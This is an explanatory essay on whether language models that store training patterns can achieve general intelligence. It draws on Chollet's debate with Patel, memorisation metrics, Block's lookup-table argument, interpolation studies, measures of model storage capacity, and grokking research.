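# Whether systems that learn by storing patterns can cope with a complex and changing world

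## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from examples. Developers run an enormous quantity of text through them and adjust them until they predict it well. The resulting systems have many skills, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Some argue that such a system stores patterns from its examples and reapplies them, while the world keeps producing situations that the stored patterns do not fit. They conclude that making the system larger cannot give it general intelligence, meaning the ability to acquire any skill a person can, about as efficiently as a person does.

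François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and was an AI researcher at Google in 2024, has argued along these lines for years. He set out the case on 11 June 2024 in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued for the models, partly, he said, to play devil's advocate. The occasion was a million-dollar prize for solving ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to resist memorisation. Memorisation here means storing specific training examples or solution patterns and reusing them with little change.

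### What Chollet and Patel disagreed about

Patel began with the breadth of the models' training data. The models "get to see everything", Patel said, or so much that people have trouble telling whether an example is new to a model. A task that is new to a person can be familiar to the model. If training already covers whatever people do, a model may never need to adapt, and Patel asked why anyone should care how well it would perform outside that range.

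Chollet answered that no one can train a model in advance on everything it might encounter. He reasoned that there are infinitely many possible tasks, so training on millions of them covers effectively none of the total. He added that the world changes every day, so even a perfect survey of today's tasks would start going out of date tomorrow.

Chollet backed this with an argument from evolution. Many insects, he said, have little need to learn because their genes and the wiring of their nervous systems fix how they respond to a given stimulus. If the human environment had been static and predictable enough, evolution would have hard-coded the best such behaviour in people too. Instead, people are born knowing very little but able to learn very efficiently. He therefore takes the existence of human intelligence as a sign that the world is not static.

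He also compared life to a strategy video game played on a half-hidden map. The player has never visited some areas and knows others only as they used to be. If the map were complete and never changed, the player could memorise the best route between every pair of points and would never need to plan. In this analogy, intelligence is the ability to find a route when the map has gaps and keeps changing.

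In a post of February 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Chollet openly conceded that memorisation works as long as there is no novelty to adapt to. Patel asked him whether it would still be memorisation if a company recorded the screens of all remote workers, trained a model on the recordings and replaced every one of them, creating trillions of dollars of output. Chollet said that it would, and that memorisation can automate almost anything if the work stays the same. He added that automation is different from intelligence.

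The two therefore agreed that a big enough memory could be extremely useful, but disagreed about how much of ordinary life is fixed enough for a memory to handle. Chollet held that every person's day is full of things that nothing has prepared them for, including the interview itself. Patel asked at what moment in a Google programmer's working day stored templates would stop being enough. Chollet did not name one, but replied that software development consists of dealing with novelty and that an employer would spot a language model in the job "probably on the first day".

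He said he would change his mind if there were a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the spot to a task that is new relative to its training data.

### How a language model is made and used

Much of the argument depends on what happens inside such a model and when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights store whatever the model has learned in training.

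Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most data, they cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. The usual penalty for each token is −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. This procedure rewards whatever predicts the text, whether that is memorisation or understanding.

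*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of Chinese models, states that the larger one has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens of text, or about twenty tokens per weight. Kimi (2026) lists 2.8 trillion weights for its K3 model. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Opus 5 as a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. The model's knowledge stops at May 2026.

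In the next stage, post-training, developers first fine-tune the model on selected examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the results without a person. The DeepSeek developers trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Post-training matters for the dispute because the model learns from its own attempts as well as from text that other people wrote.

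Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It gets any information specific to the task from its context, the text it reads before producing each new token. The context includes the user's request, any attached documents, and the model's own output so far. The DeepSeek models accept a million tokens, or several long novels' worth. A model can pick up a lot from its context. Patel's example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a dictionary and a grammar book in its context. Patel took this as learning, while Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data and reused it. Patel's description of the result fits either reading.

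Newer models also reason before they answer by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which become part of the context for what follows. The safety report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and gives a made-up justification. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, writes that being up high and being drowned have little to do with pencils or candles, and answers "coffee bean". The extra steps require more computation when the model is used.

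Finally, developers can run a model as an agent. Software called a harness passes the model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, in a loop that runs until the model reaches a goal. An agent can search the web, run a program, read the error message and try again. Its weights are still frozen, but the information it works from changes from minute to minute.

### Training distributions and benchmarks

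When Patel spoke of tasks being "in distribution", the phrase was shorthand for the training distribution: the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which a system's training data came. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, writes it for a language model as a weighted mixture,

P_pre = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M,

where each P is a source (news, computer code, scientific papers and so on) and each α is that source's share. In use, the model meets cases from some other distribution, Q. Where Q resembles the mixture, the model is on familiar ground.

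Researchers use the term distribution shift when the data a model meets in use differs from the data it was trained on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates several kinds, two of which are relevant here. In the first, the questions change, as when a programmer asks about a software tool that did not exist at training time. In the second, the questions stay the same but the right answers change, as when parliament passes a budget that sets a new tax rate. No amount of training on old questions protects a model against the second kind of shift unless its context includes the new rate.

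For large models, one usually cannot check whether a case lies inside the training distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the training mixture "usually opaque and uncontrolled", which makes it hard to say exactly what it covers. To get inputs that were certainly new to a model, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) began with a small model trained from scratch on clean children's stories, then tested it on stories with misspelt words. Patel's remark that one cannot tell what is new to the big models was accurate, so neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can easily show whether a model's success came from memory.

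Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet describes a benchmark as a fixed set of test inputs with known desired outcomes and a way of scoring the system's responses. GSM8K, which came up in the interview, consists of school arithmetic problems. In a typical problem, a class has 30 students, of whom a fifth are twelve years old, a third are thirteen and a tenth are eleven, and the system must work out how many are some other age (11 students). By June 2024 the best models got about 95% of such problems right. Patel saw this as reasoning, since the model has to handle the fractions and combine several steps. Chollet called GSM8K a memorisation benchmark, because a model can pass it by refilling a finite set of solution templates with new numbers.

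Chollet's 2019 paper gives a general reason for this suspicion. With unlimited training data, he wrote, developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like, so the score reveals little about how the system would do at anything else. We infer general ability from a person's skill at chess because the person had to learn the game with a general-purpose mind, but a chess program's skill doesn't support that inference. Generalisation, which means performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data, comes in degrees, and a benchmark may test only the mildest degree, handling new examples of a familiar kind. It may not test even that if its questions have leaked into the training data, because a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. The safety report says most developers do not track or disclose such leaks.

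### The argument in five premises

Chollet's argument is easier to examine if its steps are listed separately, as they are below. In this version, a "stock of patterns" means everything a system has stored from training that it can reapply with little change.

1. **Present systems answer by reapplying stored patterns.** This is false if they regularly work out solutions that nothing in the stock supplies.
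2. **The world keeps producing situations that no stock of patterns covers.** A stock large enough, and refreshed often enough, to cover practically everything people meet would refute this.
3. **A system that only reapplies stored patterns fails in those situations.** It would be wrong if old patterns, used almost as they stand, gave good enough answers even where they do not properly fit.
4. **General intelligence means coping with those situations, as people do.** This fails if a system could acquire human skills at a human rate without such coping, or if people turn out not to cope either.
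5. **Scaling existing methods only enlarges the stock.** To refute it, one would have to show that more computation, data or model size also makes a system better at building new solutions.

Conclusion: scaling existing methods cannot produce general intelligence.

If the premises are true and "stored pattern" means the same thing throughout, it follows that present systems fail wherever their stored patterns don't apply, that the world keeps presenting such situations, and that storing more patterns only postpones the failure. ARC Prize's *2024 University Tour* (2024), which announced a lecture tour by Chollet and his co-founder Mike Knoop, stated the conclusion more bluntly than the interview did: "Memorization is insufficient to reach general intelligence." It also said that no amount of scale would let transformers alone (the type of network behind nearly all current language models)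 learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

Patel objected to premise 2 by remarking that models see nearly everything, to premise 1 by denying that they only reapply patterns, and to premise 5 by suggesting that larger models develop ever more general abilities. Chollet partly conceded the point about premise 1. He said that a model has a limited number of weights, so it has to compress what it learns into reusable pieces, which gives it "some degree of generalization". But he argued that this generalisation stays local, meaning that the model can handle variations on what it knows but retrieves a stored solution when faced with something else, where it should build a new one. Premise 1 is therefore stronger than what Chollet said when pressed, and much depends on how broad local generalisation can be.

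The meaning of "existing methods" has also changed. In June 2024, scaling mainly meant training bigger models on more text with more computation. Patel reported that even friends who expected general intelligence within a couple of years thought this would not be enough alone. They wanted to add reinforcement learning on reasoning and more computation when the model is used. They thought these would be fairly easy to add, while Chollet thought they were the hard part. Developers have since added both, and the safety report credits them with a growing share of recent progress. Chollet revised part of his view in December 2024, after a reasoning model from OpenAI scored highly on ARC. Anyone defending premise 5 today has to show that it holds for these kinds of scaling as well.

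## What counts as memorisation

When a model solves a school arithmetic problem, Patel calls it reasoning and Chollet calls it memorisation. They disagree partly about what the model does and partly about what "memorisation" means. The meaning matters because premises 1 and 3 both depend on it, and because the word covers several methods. These methods differ greatly in what they can do with a new question, and a single problem is enough to tell them apart.

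### One problem, six methods

Return to the GSM8K problem about the class of 30 (a fifth are twelve, a third thirteen and a tenth eleven, which leaves 11 students of other ages). Suppose that a system met this problem in training, along with another about a class of 120 with the same fractions, where the answer is 44. It now gets three new questions:

- Larger class: there are 60 students, with the same fractions. How many are some other age? (The answer is 22.)
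- Fraction of the rest: of 30 students, a fifth are twelve and a third of the others are thirteen. How many are neither? (16.)
- Overlap: of 30 students, a fifth wear glasses, a third play chess and four do both. How many do neither? (18.)

A lookup table stores each question with its answer. It returns 11 for the original question, word for word, and nothing for any other.

Nearest-neighbour matching also keeps the examples unchanged, but it returns the answer to the stored question most like the new one. It always gives an answer, and here that answer is always 11, because a class of 60 is closer to 30 than to 120. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) point out that this method learns entirely by storing samples and looking them up later.

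Interpolation blends the answers of neighbouring examples. A class size of 60 is a third of the way from 30 to 120, so interpolation gives 22, a third of the way from 11 to 44, which is correct. For the other two questions it gives 11, because the stored examples differ only in class size and both questions have a class of 30. Interpolation can also be wrong between examples. If the second example were a class of 90 with a tenth of its students (9) left over, the halfway case would be a class of 60 with 7/30 left over. The correct answer would be 14 students, but interpolation would give 10, halfway between 11 and 9.

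Filling a template means storing the form of a solution, here N − N/a − N/b − N/c, and inserting the numbers from each question, leaving out any term the question does not need. This works for any class size and any fractions of the whole class. In the question about a fraction of the rest, it subtracts a third of all 30 students instead of a third of the rest, and gets 14.

A system that combines stored parts has "take a fraction of a number" and "subtract" as separate steps, and chains them in the order the wording suggests, going from 30 to 24 to 16. The same method gives the wrong answer to the overlap question, because the system subtracts the six with glasses, the ten chess players and then the four who are in both groups, which leaves 10.

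Building a new procedure means searching for a sequence of steps that the problem's wording does not supply, and checking it. The system might list the 30 students in a class, cross off the six who wear glasses, and then find that four of the ten chess players are already crossed off. It would then cross off only six more names, leaving 18.

| Method | Original | Larger class | Fraction of the rest | Overlap |
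|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11 | none | none | none |
| Nearest neighbour | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Interpolation | 11 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Filling a template | 11 | 22 | 14 | 14 |
| Combining stored parts | 11 | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| Building a new procedure | 11 | 22 | 16 | 18 |
| Correct answer | 11 | 22 | 16 | 18 |

Writing a list, crossing off names and counting are familiar steps, so even the system that built a new procedure worked from stored material. Chollet accepts this, and told Patel that building a program on the spot requires building blocks and that he was not setting memory against reasoning. The line between memorisation and something better must therefore fall somewhere between the lookup table and the new procedure, but researchers disagree about where.

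### Feldman's memorisation score

One way to draw it is to ask whether a model's answer depends on having seen one particular example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a formula, in order to prove a theorem about rare cases. Let S be a training set, A a training algorithm, xᵢ one of the examples and yᵢ its correct label. The memorisation score of that example is

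mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained on S without example i],

where h is the model that comes out of training. These are probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so two runs on the same data give different models.

Suppose the example is a photograph of a bus taken from directly above. Of 100 models trained with it, 96 label it "bus"; of 100 trained without it, 15 do. Its score is 0.96 − 0.15 = 0.81. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5, so this label counts. An ordinary photograph of a bus from the side might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because models can learn to label it from the other buses in the training set.

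Feldman shows that the average score equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data from the same source. A model with 98% accuracy on its training data and 70% on new data has an average score of about 0.28. In an extreme case that Feldman cites, researchers gave completely random labels to the pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and networks still learned to reproduce over 90% of the labels. No one can work out a random label from the other pictures, so nearly all of that success was memorisation.

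If developers delete the class problem from the training data, a model that has seen thousands of similar problems will still answer 11. The problem's score is therefore close to zero, and by Feldman's measure the model has not memorised it. Chollet would say that the model has memorised the template. Both claims can be true, because the score measures dependence on one example and the model learns a template from many. Measuring dependence on the template would require deleting every problem of that form and training the model again.

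Verbatim recall, where a model recites a passage from its training text, is different again. A famous speech may occur hundreds of times in the data. Deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so the speech's score is near zero even though the model can recite it. Usynin and colleagues note that the score is insensitive to duplicates, which some researchers consider an advantage when looking for rare memorised examples. Conversely, the bus photograph has a high score although the model cannot reproduce any of it.

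Tests of recall can understate or overstate what a model has memorised. In *SoK*, a separate survey on language models, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers usually measure what they can extract from a model, which understates what it has stored, since a better prompt might bring out more. A model can also infer a correct answer it hasn't memorised. If it has read that one person is a student of another, and that the second is a professor at a certain university, it may name the student's university without ever having seen it stated. Their survey covers facts, writing styles, ideas and algorithms as well as verbatim text. They treat memorisation loosely as learning with little generalisation, and say there is no clear boundary between the two.

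Chollet's complaint concerns stored ideas and algorithms. Neither a count of recited passages nor a low Feldman score answers it.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table in a well-known argument against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view goes back to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine.

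Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side talks sense. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types out its next line. Such a machine would pass the test, yet Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose excellent games are no evidence that he is clever.

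Block considered the objection that the machine could not discuss this week's news. He replied that the programmers could imitate an intelligent castaway who had heard no news for 25 years, or could keep updating the list. This is close to the dispute over premise 2. Updating the list does deal with change, but the people who update it do the thinking.

The table's size is a bigger obstacle to building one. Language models typically use a vocabulary of tens of thousands of word-pieces. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible exchanges of 100 pieces, each less than a minute of talk. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten continuations made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ exchanges would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

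*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a conversation a physical lookup table could sustain. It assumes that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second (200 words a minute at 5 bits a word), so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a far smaller space than any real device could use), would cover about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times as wide would add 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time a signal takes to cross the store reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds.

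Block anticipated this objection and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough for a point about the concept of intelligence, but it also means that the example does not describe any real system. A physical system that can converse for an hour must compress, storing far less than a list of conversations and generating its replies from what it stores.

Even the table's lack of intelligence is open to dispute. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) imagines that cognitive scientists have written a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up software by computing results in advance. Taken to the limit, this would automatically turn the program into a table of all its replies, without anyone having to think of them. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states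 should credit the table with them too. This weakens Block's comparison with the toaster, but only for a table made in that way. A table that programmers filled with their own replies would still only repeat what they had thought of.

### Whether compression is still memorisation

Suppose a table covers class problems with up to 1,000 students and three fractions, each from a half to a twentieth. It needs an entry for each of about 6.9 million combinations. The template N − N/a − N/b − N/c replaces them with one line, and it also works for a class of 1,001, which the table lacks. This compression generalises because the regularity holds beyond the stored cases. Compression does not always generalise, since a zip file can make the table much smaller but still returns only the entries that were stored.

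Chollet and Patel argued over a similar case called grokking. A small network learning a kind of addition first stores the individual sums, then learns the rule after much longer training. Patel took this as proof that networks can get past memorisation. Chollet said the network prunes its stored mapping until the mapping is simple enough to generalise, and described this as "memorization plus regularization" (regularisation is pressure towards simpler solutions). Patel asked whether that was just another name for generalisation, and Chollet agreed that it leads to generalisation. At this point they agree about the facts and differ only in how they describe them.

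Compression is therefore not a test for memorisation. A compressed rule generalises only as far as the regularity it captures, whether or not we call it a memory. The argument depends on what happens when the rule no longer applies, as with the template in the overlap question, and on whether the system can then do something else.

### The dispute over interpolation

Chollet also calls language models "interpolative memories", and critics often say that neural networks only interpolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that neural networks almost never interpolate under the usual geometric definition.

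That definition treats each example as a point in space, with one dimension for each number that describes it. The convex hull of the examples is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In one dimension it is a line segment, and in two it is a polygon. Handling a new case is interpolation if the case lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside. A case inside the hull must fall within the range of the examples in every direction, which becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. When d is large, a new case is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. That is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions, and about 10¹¹⁵ for the 784 pixels of a small picture of a handwritten digit.

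They found the same pattern in real data, including the internal representations that networks compute from images. They took 512-number representations of ImageNet pictures from a trained network and kept only some of the numbers. When they kept 10, 90% of the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. That share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They concluded that networks in use are extrapolating, and that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises.

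This refutes "it only interpolates" if interpolating means staying inside the convex hull of the training data, but it does not refute Chollet. Nearest-neighbour matching only stores examples and looks them up, yet it also gives answers for points outside the hull, often correct ones if the points are close by. Success outside the hull therefore does not show that a system is doing more than memorising.

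Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the space in which one measures. A point on a curve lies between the curve's two ends when measured along the curve, but off the straight line that joins them. He took networks that classify small images, compressed the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer, and found that four to eight numbers were enough for the networks to classify as well as before. In that smaller space, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that such compression can mislead. Each corner of a many-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the others, but when they flattened the cube's corners, the resulting pictures no longer showed this. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers this concern,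 because it shows that the smaller space keeps what the network needs for its task.

When he used 16 numbers, about half the test images lay inside the hull, so he could also compare the two halves. An image's distance from the nearest training example predicted errors better than whether it lay inside the hull. This fits Chollet's idea of local generalisation and a remark in *Over-parameterization* (2022), which places all test images outside the training hull but calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited". *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that, as inputs become less like the training data, predictions drift towards a constant, often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. A template, by contrast, handles a class of three million as easily as a class of 30. These experiments mostly concern networks that answer in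 a single pass, so we can learn little from them about language models that write out their working.

The philosopher Toby Ord has shown that the direction in which a new case differs from the examples matters as well as its distance from them. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) separates cases that lie beyond the examples from cases that lie off to the side, in a direction in which the examples do not vary at all. He calls generalising to the second kind hyperpolation. If a training set has class problems of every size and every fraction, but none with overlapping groups, then a problem with overlapping groups lies neither between the examples nor further along any line through them.

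Ord shows that such cases can sometimes be solved. A lamp near a wall casts a patch of light whose curved edge is a hyperbola. Someone who knows only the curve can guess that it is a slice through a cone, a simpler shape than the slice, and can then predict the light anywhere in the room. The guess works because the cone is a simple whole that explains the curve, and its success depends little on the distance to the nearest known point on the wall.

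### Skill, intelligence and fetching programs

In his 2019 paper, Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. Suppose two systems both get 95% of fraction problems right, one after ten million worked examples and the other after twenty. They are equally skilled, but the second is far more intelligent by this definition, provided it didn't start out knowing more about fractions. Chollet also separates the process of intelligence from its products. A chess program is a product of its programmers' intelligence, much like the replies in Block's table, and both Chollet and Block judge a performance by how it was produced.

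In the interview with Patel, Chollet applied the same idea to single problems. He called filling in a stored template "program fetching" and contrasted it with building a new program from pieces of existing ones. His example of fetching was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said that models could do it for shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed for nine. A system that had the general rule would work equally well for any shift. His claim was about models of June 2024, but it illustrates the kind of evidence that would distinguish a stored case from a stored rule.

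Building a new program requires a search, which fetching a stored one avoids. With 20 kinds of step, there are about ten trillion programs ten steps long, and each extra step multiplies the number by 20. Any practical system has to combine lookup and search, because lookup alone would need an impossible amount of memory and blind search an impossible amount of time. Chollet proposed using a neural network trained on past cases to guide a search over programs. He thinks people work in a similar way, as when a mathematician proving a theorem searches step by step, guided by the shape of proofs seen before.

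Patel's objection starts from this mixture. A model with limited room does better to store one program that serves many skills than a separate program for each, so he expected the pressure to compress to push larger models from single skills towards a general ability to learn. He asked Chollet whether that would count as intelligence. Chollet said it would not. He argued that there are infinitely many possible skills, so adding skills never amounts to a general ability to learn them. He also thought larger models would get no further than local generalisation, because a neural network is a smooth curve fitted to data.

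The answer about infinitely many skills misses part of Patel's point. One of the patterns a model stores could be a method for building solutions by trying an arrangement of steps, checking the result and revising. The model would retrieve that method from memory and use it to produce procedures it had never stored. Ord gives a partial example in systems that turn a photograph into a short video. A single photograph contains no information about change over time, so the system has to go outside it in the way he calls hyperpolation. It can do this because its training examples showed pictures together with what happened next. Ord says that most systems learn a generalisation, whereas these learn how to generalise, presumably mainly by interpolating and extrapolating from their training examples.

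The example supports Patel only partly, because the system learned to handle one kind of novelty from a great many instances of it. It does show that a system can both retrieve stored patterns and construct something new. Chollet's remaining reason, that a curve fitted to data can generalise only so far, is an empirical claim. His evidence in June 2024 was that models failed at ARC puzzles whose solution programs are short and simple. By December a reasoning model was scoring highly on them.

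### Two readings of "memorisation-based"

On a strong reading, a memorisation-based system can only fetch stored examples and templates and fill in the gaps. Premise 3 is then plausible, because such a system answers 14 to both the fraction-of-the-rest question and the overlap question. It will do no better whenever a situation's structure differs from everything it has stored, except where a rough answer is good enough. But Premise 1 is much less secure, because Chollet himself says that models store reusable pieces, and a chain of thought at least gives current models a chance to arrange those pieces in new ways.

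On a weak reading, a system is memorisation-based if it builds everything it does out of stored parts. Premise 1 then holds, because a model has only its trained weights and its current input to work with. But Premise 3 loses its support, because the system that solved the overlap question also used only stored parts. People do too, if Chollet is right that building a program always requires building blocks.

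If "stored pattern" has its weak reading in premise 1 and its strong reading in premise 3, the conclusion does not follow, because the term has changed meaning. Chollet's considered view, that models generalise but only locally, falls between the two readings and avoids this problem. The argument then depends on how far from its training data a model can still recombine what it has stored, which no definition of memorisation can settle.

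## What language models store and what they compute

The strong reading of premise 1 is that a language model can only retrieve what it has stored. Such a model would need enough capacity to store everything it retrieves, so measuring how much a model can store is one way to start testing that reading.

### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. No rule connects the tokens, so a model can predict them only if it has stored them.

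The measurement relies on a link between prediction and compression. Picking one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a random sequence of 64 tokens contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that gives the right token a probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If training has raised p from 1/2,048 to 1/2, the token takes 1 bit instead of 11, and the weights must hold the other 10. Morris and colleagues added up these reductions over the whole training set.

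The models tested had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. Every model stored a small training set completely. As the set grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 training sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not add storage.

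Other estimates are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found about 2 bits per weight for invented facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training, and 0.7 bits after they rounded the weights to 4-bit numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test of Morris and colleagues with random labels, in 96 training runs, and found 0.78 bits per weight. The figure depends on the material and the training, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

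At 3.6 bits per weight, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, with its 1.6 trillion weights, could hold about 5.8 trillion bits. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Suppose, generously, that it could give every next token a probability of one half without storing anything about the particular text. Storing the text exactly would still take one bit per token, or 33 trillion bits, nearly six times what the weights could hold. This extrapolates far beyond the small models that the 3.6-bit figure comes from, but the gap is wide enough to conclude that the model is not a table of its training text.

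The DeepSeek model could still hold a very large number of solution patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li expect a model with 7 billion weights to store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. At the same 2 bits per weight, the DeepSeek model could store over 200 times as much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate, that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data, but the DeepSeek model has more weights than that. If a solution template takes 1,000 bits, about three billion templates would fit. The capacity figures are therefore evidence against word-for-word storage, but they are consistent with Chollet's account, in which models store templates.

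Morris and colleagues then turned to real text, where a model can often predict a passage it has not stored. To distinguish storage from generalisation, they compared each model with a reference model that had learned from much more text. If encoding a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with the model being studied, the latter has stored 40 bits about that particular passage. They count whatever the reference model can also predict as generalisation.

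A model mostly stored individual passages as long as the training set fitted within its capacity. Its predictions of new text got worse as the set approached that limit, then improved quickly once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left to store examples separately has to share information between them, and that this shared information helps it predict new text.

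The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every passage from training. With the largest sets, they completed passages from training hardly more often than passages they had never seen. A model can therefore continue a passage exactly by predicting well, without having memorized it. However, the researchers had removed all duplicates, so the result is weak evidence about text that appears online hundreds of times, such as a famous speech or a benchmark question.

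Like Feldman's score, their accounting fails to count a template learned from thousands of similar problems as memorisation, because the reference model learns it too. Hartmann and colleagues note that it is easier to tell recall from reasoning by looking at a model's weights than by looking at its behaviour.

### How a small network went from storing sums to computing them

Researchers can see most clearly how a network works when it is small enough to analyse part by part. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network started with no information about their order, such as that 61 comes after 60. In one run, on modular division with half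 the table for training, the network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but it needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what had happened inside such a network. Theirs learned addition modulo 113, where a sum that reaches 113 starts again from zero, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. By the end of training, it found its answers in three steps:

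1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. It does this for a handful of different values of k.
2. It combines the angles of the two numbers by multiplying cosines and sines, as in the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result represents the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for each k and adds up the results. The cosine equals 1 when c is correct, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

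Sums wrap around at 113 without a separate operation, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns. So an angle of 130/113 of a turn points the same way as 17/113 of a turn. With k = 1 alone, the scores for 17 and 18 would be almost the same (1 and 0.998), which is why the network needs several values of k.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the network's change from one method to the other. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes it developed the angle method, although it still did badly on new pairs. They could tell because deleting the angle method's contribution now made the answers worse even for memorised pairs. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the stored sums faded and performance on new pairs improved sharply. The training procedure included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights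 towards zero and so favours one compact rule over thousands of separate entries.

The finished network calculates the answers to nearly 9,000 pairs that were not in its training data. This refutes the claim that neural networks can only store examples, but the success is narrow. The network trained on the same few thousand pairs thousands of times and learned one rule for one task, which Chollet could call a very good template. A language model trains on most of its text far fewer times and has to use the same weights for a great many tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* describes the outcome as a competition between the time a model takes to memorise and the time it takes to generalise, and in a large model the result may differ from task to task.

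### How language models do arithmetic

Language models do arithmetic by combining crude rules of thumb. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched several models, including one from Meta with 8 billion weights, for the parts that produce the answers to short arithmetic problems. They found a small set of neurons (single processing units) that each follow one such rule. One neuron might respond whenever the first number lies in a certain range, another whenever the result should end in a certain digit. Each neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its rule. No single rule is enough to pick out the right answer, but that answer fits more rules than any other, so it usually ends up the most probable.

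The researchers checked this by disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem, and accuracy on that problem fell. They concluded that the models use what they called a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorised list of sums.

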